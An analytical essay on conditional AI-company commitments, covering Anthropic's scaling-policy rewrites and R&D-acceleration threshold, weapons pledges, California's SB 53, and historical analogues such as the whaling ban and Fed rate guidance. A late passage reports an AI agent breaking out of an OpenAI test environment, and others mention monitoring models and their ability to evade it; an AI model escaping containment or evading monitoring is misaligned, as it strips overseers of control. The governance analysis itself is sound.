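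In the opening of the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic replies that it "always intended for our RSP to be a living document". Earlier versions support this, since they included an amendment procedure and Anthropic wrote that it expected to keep refining its approach. But when the company loosened many of the details in October 2024, it wrote in the change log that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably conclude that the tests and thresholds might change but the central commitment would stay. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but that does not fully answer people who had relied on the commitment.

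Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, mainly because of the pause commitment, but became more positive. They emphasize that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It weakened its promises about future safeguards, particularly protection against theft by states, which it now only recommends to the industry. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave a commitment in its policy that it won't follow.

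They also admit that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If other well-informed observers agreed, the rewrite did less harm than it seems to have, but only because the original promise was worth less. They worry more that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

Amendments can also make a policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But three months later, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete report. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and everyone else with that clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some of the evidence was very sensitive and that the company was growing. The change matters because fewer employees may now be able to check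 the company's safety claims, although a problem known to 200 people would still be fairly hard to keep secret.

The nonbinding goals have had some effect too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to develop an internal method of defeating its own safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program. It finished the work in October 2026, almost three months before its target date. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product.

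### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Events in November 2026 came close to testing the old commitment. One threshold in version 2.2 was two years of average AI progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). Beyond that threshold, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing its models.

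The new policy still refers to a doubling of the rate of progress but measures it differently. Anthropic now compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. The company revised this definition in April and again in July, so it used three versions in less than five months.

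The exact wording mattered because the result was so close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the required 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the review, disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

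On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Under version 3.4, the company plans to respond with more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, alignment assessments and outside review of its Risk Reports. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation.

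This fits the argument that a company is more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder. It also fits the critics' suspicion, because Anthropic removed the strict consequence less than nine months before announcing that it had reached the threshold. The old definition used a different baseline, so the same progress might not have triggered the old promise.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The delay is some evidence against Mowshowitz's conclusion, a month earlier, that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own.

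The delay is itself a "not until it is ready" limit, since Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic set the length of the delay and decides whether to extend it. The delay may not have cost the company much, because its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. It is evidence that a company can use its discretion cautiously, but not that it would do so when caution would seriously hurt its business.

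Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". That promise depends entirely on what the company believes, which outsiders cannot check.

### Pledges with no readiness condition

Anthropic's pause commitment may have been fragile because it was conditional. Google's pledge against weapons work is a useful comparison because it had no readiness condition. In June 2018, after employee protests over Project Maven, chief executive Sundar Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Pichai did not suggest that better technology would change this, though he wrote that Google would adapt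 its approach as it learned.

Google removed the whole list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They did not need to argue that AI had become reliable enough for weapons, because the pledge had never depended on that.

OpenAI's usage policy used to prohibit "military and warfare" uses by name. On 10 January 2024 the company removed that general ban but still told customers not to use its service to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said the update made its policies clearer. After The Intercept reported the deletion two days later, the company said that some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, fitted its mission. About two years later it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's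 classified work.

Google and OpenAI dropped limits that had no readiness condition, so such conditions cannot fully explain why companies abandon their limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all change their promises without anyone else's consent. Google's pledge lasted more than six and a half years and Anthropic's pause commitment less than two and a half, but three cases are far too few to show whether limits with a readiness condition last longer than those without one.

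A readiness condition makes it easier to challenge the company's explanation. If Anthropic dropped its weapons line because of foreign competition, critics could reply that competition does not make Claude more reliable. Google's employees could object that the company had abandoned its pledge, but the pledge stated no test they could use to reject its explanation. On the other hand, a readiness condition can make evasion harder to notice, because a company can falsely declare its technology ready without deleting or changing its promise.

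### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

Companies may also neglect a promise they cannot rewrite alone. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft and help people recognize AI-generated content. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

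*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to grade companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 percent. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. The average score for that was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

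A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise, because it may protect its models well and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. But the public cannot distinguish that company from one that did nothing, and a company that nobody can check has little need to rewrite its promise. Anthropic stated in version 2.2 of its scaling policy that the policy helped to satisfy the White House commitments, so it was relying partly on a policy it could change to fulfil commitments it could not change alone.

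### What California's law enforces

California has gone further by making some of these policies enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. If a company violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

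This improves on a voluntary policy, because a company that secretly ignores its framework now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. But the law lets developers set most of their own standards and change them later. A company that makes a material change has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Under the act, neither the attorney general nor anyone else has to approve the change, and the justification does not have to be good. If a similar law applied to the school, the state could fine it for putting 25 pupils in a class while the limit was 24, but not for raising the limit to 28.

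SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but the company handles its duties under that law in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. The attorney general would therefore enforce those documents first, although a misleading statement in the scaling policy might still break the law. Even if the scaling policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could probably have made the same change, since it published its reasons the same day.

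The penalty is also small compared with a large government contract. One million dollars is half a percent of the $200 million maximum in Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. A company could face several penalties, and the publicity might hurt it more than the fines, but the law would not deter every profitable breach.

SB 53 does even less to protect the limit on autonomous weapons. The act covers harms including incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company's framework therefore does not have to address lawful military use. If Anthropic let the department put Claude in autonomous weapons before the technology was ready, California would probably have no case under the act.

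## How conditional bans and promises fared outside AI

Governments and central banks made "not until" commitments long before AI companies did, and some are old enough that their outcomes are known. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling until it had reassessed the science. In 1997 the British government made joining the euro depend on five economic tests. In 2012 the US Federal Reserve tied low interest rates to the unemployment rate.

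| | Whaling ban | US interest rates | Britain and the euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How measurable the condition was | A scientific assessment by 1990, with no threshold | Unemployment of 6.5 percent, plus conditions on inflation | Five questions with no pass marks |
| Who decided | Member governments, by a three-quarters majority | The central bank's own committee | The Treasury judged the tests, and voters would have had to approve joining |
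| Default | No commercial catches | Rates stay near zero | Britain keeps the pound |
| What happened as the condition came near | Members accepted a method for setting safe catches, but kept the ban until they could agree on inspection | The committee dropped the number and kept rates low | The Treasury found progress, but not enough |

### The whaling moratorium

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) created a commission of member governments to control catches. Its preamble combines conservation with the "orderly development of the whaling industry", so the founders expected whaling to continue. In 1972 the commission had 14 members, and it rejected a United Nations conference's call for a ten-year halt, preferring to set separate limits for each species and stock. By 1982 that approach had run into problems, and the size of some stocks was uncertain. At that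 year's annual meeting, which 37 members attended, a three-quarters majority voted for a general ban.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coast. Members would keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest would assess its effects and "consider modification".

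The members promised only to consider lifting the ban if the whales recovered, and they did not specify how many whales would be enough. But a whaling country could easily expect the ban to be lifted once they did.

The scientific work went well. The International Whaling Commission spent over eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales hunters can safely take from a plentiful stock, according to its publication *The 'moratorium'*. Members accepted a draft specification in 1992, according to the commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), and endorsed the procedure itself in 1994, according to a commission press release. The ban then seemed close to ending. That year *Whales for missiles*, an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, described the end as "perhaps less than a year away".

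The whaling ban did not end. The members had also agreed that whaling could not resume without a scheme of inspection and observation to make sure that hunters stayed within their limits. A working group took this up in 1994, and the members were still divided in 2010. That year, the International Whaling Commission (2010) circulated a compromise written by its chair and vice-chair, explaining that a group of governments had asked for it after seven or eight months of talks failed to produce full consensus. The members did not adopt the compromise.

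Whaling countries and their supporters saw this as bad faith. They argued that the 1982 wording treats whales as a resource to manage and requires the commission to consider new catch limits once it has assessed the science. They said governments that opposed all whaling were using inspection as an excuse. doc.surf's *International Whaling Commission*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, reports that in 2018 the members voted to adopt a declaration that the commission's purpose was conservation and that they would protect whales in perpetuity. The vote gives the accusation some support, because a government that believes this has no use for a safe catch limit.

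A catch limit protects whales only if whalers obey it. Soviet fleets had for years secretly killed far more whales than they reported, so it was reasonable to ask for inspection. In the 1992 resolution that accepted the draft method, the members also reaffirmed their conditions for using it and noted that more steps remained, so opponents of whaling did not invent the requirement after the scientists had finished.

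By 1992, the condition for lifting the ban had grown to include inspection, which is not in the 1982 paragraph. The new requirement was sensible, but it also suited governments that would not have voted for whaling on any terms. An outsider could not easily tell which governments wanted better inspection and which only wanted delay.

The second group could keep the ban without a majority, because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1994 Japan asked for an interim allowance of 50 minke whales for its coastal communities and lost by 14 votes to 9, with 7 abstentions. It would have needed 18 of the 23 votes. In 2006, at St Kitts and Nevis, the whaling side won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. But lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so it stayed in place.

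Suppose the countries had cast the same votes on the ban itself, under different rules.

| Rule | Votes as in 1994 (14 to keep, 9 to end) | Votes as in 2006 (32 to keep, 33 to end) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban stays unless three-quarters vote to end it | Stays | Stays |
| Ban stays unless a simple majority votes to end it | Stays | Ends |
| Ban ends unless a simple majority votes to renew it | Stays | Ends |
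| Ban ends unless three-quarters vote to renew it | Ends | Ends |

With a simple majority, the default matters only if the vote is tied. With a three-quarters majority, the default decides the result in both years, even though the whales and the science are the same in every row. Under the last rule, the ban would have lapsed in 1994, before there was an inspection scheme, even though most of the countries voting opposed even a small hunt. This is only arithmetic, since governments would have bargained differently under another rule and the real vote in 1994 concerned 50 whales.

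The default also did not bind every country. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union as having objected in time, which exempted them from the ban. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its own catch limits.

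Japan left the commission. In December 2018 it announced that it would resume commercial whaling in its own waters the following July and stop whaling in the Southern Hemisphere. Keeping a conditional limit for a long time can therefore drive out members who think the condition has been met. Supporters of the ban lost whatever influence they had over Japan inside the commission, though they could count the end of its southern hunts as a gain.

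### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

The American condition was much easier to check. On 12 December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep its main interest rate between 0 and 0.25 percent "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent. Projected inflation one to two years ahead also had to be no more than half a percentage point above the 2 percent goal, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation had to remain stable.

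A separate government agency publishes the unemployment rate every month, so the Federal Reserve could not declare the threshold met by changing its own assessment. The inflation conditions left more room for judgement, because the announcement did not specify whose projections would count or how the committee would recognize stable expectations. The committee also said it would consider other information and that it "currently anticipates" low rates, which is weaker than a promise.

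Unemployment then fell faster than the committee had expected. When the Federal Reserve began a program of bond purchases in September 2012, many forecasters thought the unemployment rate would stay near 8 percent throughout 2014, but it was down to 7 percent by November 2013. At that point the chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that the committee's numbers were "thresholds, not triggers", meaning that crossing one would only make it appropriate to consider raising interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), the committee now expected to hold interest rates near zero until "well past" the time unemployment dropped below 6.5 percent.

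A reporter asked Bernanke why the committee had not simply picked another number. He said that unemployment was probably the best single indicator of the labor market, but that near the threshold the committee also wanted to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, wages, long-term unemployment and the share of people in the workforce.

Discouraged workers who stop looking for jobs can make the unemployment rate misleading. Suppose 100 people are working or looking for work, and seven of them have no job. If one of the seven gives up looking, official unemployment falls from 7 percent to about 6.1 percent, because the agency now counts six unemployed people out of 99. The rate has crossed the threshold although nobody has found a job. Bernanke thought that discouragement probably explained part of the decline in the workforce, along with an aging population.

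In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped its 6.5 percent unemployment threshold. It said it would instead assess progress toward maximum employment and 2 percent inflation using "a wide range of information", and that its policy intentions had not changed. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, explained in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014) that the threshold had been useful while unemployment was well above it, because the committee could be confident that the economy was far from full employment. As the rate approached 6.5 percent, she said, people wanted to know what the committee would do next, which the threshold did not specify.

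A single number may be good evidence that a weapon is not ready but poor evidence that it is ready, as with Karnofsky's easy tests for dangerous capabilities.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, one participant wanted to keep the threshold until unemployment reached it, because removing it early might look like a plan to raise rates sooner. Another preferred new thresholds of 5.5 percent for unemployment and 2.25 percent for projected inflation. Most wanted a general description instead. Fox Business' *With QE Winding Down, Fed Shifts Focus to Rate Guidance* reported that the question was contentious enough for the committee to hold an unusual teleconference two weeks before the meeting.

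Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the change. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the old thresholds had been highly effective at shaping market expectations. The new wording gave little idea of what maximum employment meant, and he thought this uncertainty would hold back the economy. He also worried that people would think the committee was content with inflation below 2 percent. His own proposal would have kept rates low at least until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, with an explicit exception for risks to financial stability.

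Kocherlakota's proposal shows that the committee could have replaced the old number with a new one. Instead, it chose wording that left it more freedom, just as the old number was about to stop constraining it. A cynic might have expected it to use that freedom to raise rates early.

The Federal Reserve said that it would keep interest rates low at least until unemployment reached 6.5 percent, and it did. Unemployment fell below that threshold in April 2014, but the first rate rise came about 20 months later, on 16 December 2015 (Federal Reserve, *FOMC Statement*, 2015). By then, the projection for average unemployment that year was 5.0 percent, according to Haver Analytics' *FOMC Increases Federal Funds Rate; Suggests More to Come* (2015). Abandoning the threshold did not break the commitment, because the Federal Reserve had not promised to raise rates at 6.5 percent.

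The commitment was also easy to keep. Inflation was below the goal throughout, so the committee had no strong reason to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold. The guidance could therefore have been largely Delphic, meaning a forecast rather than a promise. A surge in prices while many people were still out of work would have tempted the committee most to break the commitment, but the inflation conditions would have let it raise rates in that case.

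### Britain's five economic tests

Britain had negotiated the right to stay out of the euro. In October 1997 the new Labour government's finance minister, Gordon Brown, told Parliament that it would join a successful single currency if the economic case was "clear and unambiguous". According to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, he also promised a referendum and virtually ruled out joining before the next election. HM Treasury's *UK Membership of the Single Currency* (1997) sets out the five tests for judging the economic case:

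- whether Britain's business cycle and economic structure were compatible enough with the euro area's for it to "live comfortably" with euro interest rates permanently
- whether there was "sufficient flexibility" to deal with problems
- whether joining would encourage firms to invest in Britain
- how it would affect the financial services industry
- whether it would promote growth, stability and a lasting increase in jobs

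These were serious questions, and Brown later explained the first with an example. Suppose inflation rises by one percentage point in Britain alone. The Bank of England would normally raise interest rates by about 1.5 points, making borrowing more expensive even after inflation. If Britain joined the euro, it would make up only a fifth of the euro area's economy, so the European Central Bank would raise rates by only about a third of a point. Borrowing in Britain would then become cheaper in real terms, when it should become more expensive to bring inflation down.

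None of the tests had a pass mark, though. In 1997 British interest rates were 7 percent and the main French and German rates were 3.3 percent. By June 2003 the gap between Britain and the euro area had fallen to about 1.75 points, Brown told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). The Treasury could have called this convergence, since the gap had fallen by more than half. Or it could have pointed to lasting differences, such as Britain's volatile housing market, and said that the gap might widen again. It took the second view, which was reasonable, but nobody could have predicted that choice from the wording of the test.

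Brown announced that Britain had passed only the test on financial services. It had failed on convergence and flexibility, and would pass on investment and jobs once it had enough of both. Two vague judgements thus decided four of the five results. The overall standard was also demanding, because economic data are rarely "clear and unambiguous" (Centre for European Reform, 2003). Ministers could always find some ambiguity if they wanted to stay out of the euro, or say that the remaining doubts were small if they wanted to join.

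The Treasury controlled the timing as well. The government had promised an assessment within two years of the 2001 election. Dave Ramsden, the Treasury official who presented the findings to Brown and Prime Minister Tony Blair, recalls in *The Euro* that officials could answer questions about the date by saying that the assessment could not start until they had finished the "preliminary and technical work". That work produced 18 studies and made the assessment more thorough, but it also let the department judging the tests choose when to begin within the two-year limit.

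Many people thought the analysis was for show. Kay (2003), in *Political decisions are not a matter of statistics*, called it "a charade" the month before it came out, and wrote that he had not met anyone who was waiting to read it before making up their mind. He thought competent officials work out what answer the boss wants and adjust their assumptions to fit. The Conservative politician Michael Portillo told Parliament that the government had invented the tests to "bamboozle" people into treating a political and constitutional question as an economic one (Hansard, 2003). Daneshkhu (2003) reported that a parliamentary committee also criticized Brown for suppressing debate on the assessment.

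Ramsden denies that the tests were for show. He says he never felt under political pressure, that Brown kept his distance from the work, and that the answer became clear to him only in February 2003. He read out an early version of the conclusion on 1 April, before Blair and Brown agreed the final language in May, which suggests their negotiations did not determine the result. Ed Balls, Brown's chief economic adviser, had also drawn on established research about when countries benefit from sharing a currency. *Assessing the Assessment*, a review for the International Monetary Fund by Cottarelli and Escolano (2004), found some gaps but called the breadth and depth of the work impressive. They thought filling the gaps would not necessarily have changed the conclusion.

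Ramsden also admits that the Treasury was "inherently cautious on currency choices", and that this matched the incentives of its political leaders. Officials could have been honest and still leaned toward staying out. Because there were no pass marks, an outsider could not tell a cautious reading of the evidence from a biased one. The 18 published studies helped other economists check the analysis, but not the final judgement about how much convergence was enough.

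Ramsden argues that the euro area's later troubles vindicated the decision. Those troubles support staying out and show that a decision-maker with discretion can choose well. They are weaker evidence that the tests were well designed. By his own account, the assessment contained only one short factual paragraph on financial stability, which became one of the biggest problems for countries inside and outside the euro.

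Nobody ever announced that Britain had passed all five tests for joining the euro. In 2010 a new coalition government ruled out joining during that Parliament, and the finance minister told Parliament that the Treasury was "redeploying" its last official working on euro preparations. The government did not want to join, so it had no need to apply the tests and replaced "not until" with a refusal.

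### Why none of these limits ended early

Three cases are too few to show how often conditional limits fail. People still write about these three partly because they were important and controversial, and a limit that ended quietly on schedule would have had much less written about it. The deciders were also public bodies, which do not earn revenue from declaring a condition met, whereas an AI company might. The whaling votes do not fully separate the effect of the voting rule from that of what governments wanted, since Japan's request in 1994 did not win even a simple majority.

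Better measurement did little to decide these outcomes. The whaling commission kept its ban even after accepting a scientific method. The Federal Reserve dropped a clear numerical threshold and kept rates low. In both cases, those who could block a change were content with the default. A quarter of the votes could preserve the whaling ban, and low inflation gave the Federal Reserve little reason to raise rates quickly. Britain's Treasury was also cautious, and it could keep the pound by finding that the case for the euro was not yet clear.

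The limit on weapons use could fail in the other direction. If Anthropic and the department both came to want Claude in a weapon, no third party would have a say in the decision, and a test as loose as Britain's would not stop them.

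## Terms that would bind more firmly

A firmer limit needs a more precise test, someone other than the company and the customer to apply it, and a reason for both to accept the result. If the test were only made more precise, the company and the customer could still agree to ignore it.

### A test fixed in advance

If the parties choose the test before either of them wants a particular answer, outsiders can later tell a false declaration of readiness from a true one. Setting a fixed figure for passing the test also protects the customer, because a company that dislikes weapons work can't keep raising a standard it has agreed to. But the company may find a way to reach that figure without making the weapon safer.

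AI companies argued over this problem in late 2026, when they discussed limits on how capable their models may become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, so this too is a "not until" limit.

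Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

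Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, since it could then raise the limit whenever it liked, but would be too harsh if an outsider judged them.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks to using perplexity as the measure. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for things like solving problems and writing code. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and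 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

The second drawback is that a developer could make the perplexity figure worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) pointed out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4, and its developer changes the training so that the model gives a probability of only one in a million to 2 percent of the words in a text. Its perplexity rises to about 5.1, though it may reason as well as before.

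Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to depart from what people intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

Larsen and colleagues still thought the proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because perplexity is at least a concrete number. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Gaming several measures at once is harder, but the companies would then have to agree on what happens when a model passes three and fails the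 fourth.

A weapons test could avoid some of these problems by measuring what the weapon hits instead of how the model was built. Outsiders could also choose the trials after the company had frozen the model, so engineers could not train it to pass them.

### An independent decider

Letting an outsider decide would help when the company and the department both want to call Claude ready, but only if the outsider knows enough about the technology to disagree with them. Amodei has proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access", and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators like these could learn enough to judge a model, but the company would still make the decision if they could only report what they found.

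An outsider may also be less independent than it looks if the company chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and these factories cut their pollution.

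Weapons are harder to check than chimneys, however. The evaluators would need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw, so the department could exclude anyone it found too strict. It could also object that an unelected panel should not delay a weapon that elected leaders want. That objection is weaker if elected officials set the acceptable error rate and the panel only tests whether the weapon meets it.

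### Control that changes hands

The same party does not have to decide in all circumstances. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) describes a founder who has no money and needs an investor. The founder enjoys running the business, while the investor cares only about the return. If the business later does badly, closing it may be best for them jointly, but the founder will want to carry on. They can't usefully agree to close it "if its prospects are poor", because a court could not judge them.

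They can instead agree on a signal that a court can see, such as a missed loan payment. The founder keeps control while he pays, and the investor takes over if he doesn't. A sound business may miss a payment because a customer paid late, so the signal is imperfect. But Aghion and Bolton showed that transferring control this way can be better than always leaving it with the same side, if the signal is accurate enough and neither side's interests reliably lead to the best choice.

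A weapons limit could use a trial as its signal. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is ready when a customer asks for it. Using a ready system is worth 10 to everyone affected, and using an unready one is worth −20. The company wants the sale and would always approve it, while a cautious outside board would always refuse. The company decides if the system passes the trial, and the board decides if it fails.

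| Who decides | Average result |
|---|---|
| Always the company | −5 |
| Always the board | 0 |
| Depends on a trial that is right 90 percent of the time | +3.5 |
| Depends on a trial that is right 60 percent of the time | −1 |

The trial has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to be better than always refusing. If the loss from using an unready system were 100 instead of 20, that threshold would rise to about 91 percent.

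Letting the trial settle the matter automatically would give the same results in this example, but a real board could investigate. If the system failed because of a broken sensor, the board could order another trial.

Unlike the founder, who has no money to buy back control, an AI company has plenty and could offer the board's members jobs or research funding. The contract would have to bar them from accepting either.

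### Money at stake

Schelling's house buyer made his limit believable by betting $5,000 that he would keep to it. A company could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke its limit. In the earlier model, breaking a checkable condition cost the company 6, so the limit failed when the gain from selling rose to 8. Adding a deposit of 2 would be just enough to maintain the limit. Under the vague condition, where outsiders catch only one false claim in ten, the deposit would have to be 65. If each unit is $100 million, the deposit would be $200 million for the checkable condition and $6.5 billion for the vague one, so a deposit is much more practical once there is a good test.

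Even with a good test, the deposit would have to be large to keep a company from giving in to a government. If refusing cost the company $2 billion, as it might have in Anthropic's dispute with the department, the deposit would have to be $1.4 billion.

A deposit also gives a company that has secretly broken the limit another reason to hide the evidence. A forfeited deposit should not go to the department, which could agree to give it back if it also wanted the sale. A fund for people injured by the weapon would have more reason to collect the money.

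### Defaults and delays

People may disagree for a long time about whether a weapon is ready. If the limit stays in place during the dispute, a customer cannot escape it just by starting an argument. But anyone who opposes the weapon on other grounds has a reason to prolong the dispute, as some governments may have done over inspection of whaling. A deadline for the decision and a duty to publish reasons would help.

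Laws on AI face the same choice. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the government has only the power to block, a company may go ahead unless officials act, whereas a law requiring approval would make the company wait. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because officials may not be confident enough either to block a model or to approve it.

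A delay can also keep a company from rewriting a limit. In the earlier model, a company that could openly rewrite its condition did so when the gain from selling passed 3. Suppose a looser condition takes effect only after a year, and there is a 40 percent chance that the customer will still want the weapon by then. A gain of 5.5 is now worth 2.2 to the company on average, so it keeps the limit. A gain of 8 is worth 3.2, so the company still rewrites the condition.

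A company might need to correct a bad rule quickly, so the delay before a change takes effect should apply only to changes that loosen the limit. Even that delay could do harm in a war. OpenAI's *Our principles* promises openness about "when, how, and why" those principles change. That promise gives people an explanation but no time to object beforehand.

Requiring a large majority to change the terms would help only if the voters have different interests. A four-fifths vote of a board is a weak safeguard if the founders chose all its members. The two parties to a contract can also usually agree to amend it, whatever it says about amendments. But under the Restatement of Contracts, if a contract gives an outsider a right and states that the parties may not change it, they generally can't remove that right by a later agreement between themselves.

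### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that is willing to refuse a use but fears losing the business to a less careful rival can promise to hold back as long as its rivals do. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. In September an AI agent broke out of one of OpenAI's closed test environments, and OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". If so, a company can pause alone, at least after a scare, but may not be willing to do so often.

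Any one rival can end a company's promise to keep a limit only while all its rivals do. If each of five rivals has a 90 percent chance of keeping to the limit, and their choices are independent, the chance that they all will is only 59 percent. If Anthropic's red line on weapons had depended on rivals, it might not have lasted two days, since OpenAI reached its agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. Anthropic could have argued that OpenAI had a red line too, but it would have had to rely on the weaker wording in OpenAI's contract. An agreement between competitors to refuse the same customer could also break antitrust law.

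Kaplan says companies could adopt the perplexity limits individually, without a formal agreement. Getting them all to adopt the same limit would still be hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to reach agreement.

Amodei thinks a good example can help persuade other companies. He writes that when people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This may work for practices that help with recruitment and require little sacrifice. Anthropic's example did not persuade OpenAI or Google to refuse the department's terms, though employees at both companies supported Anthropic.

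### Laws and treaties

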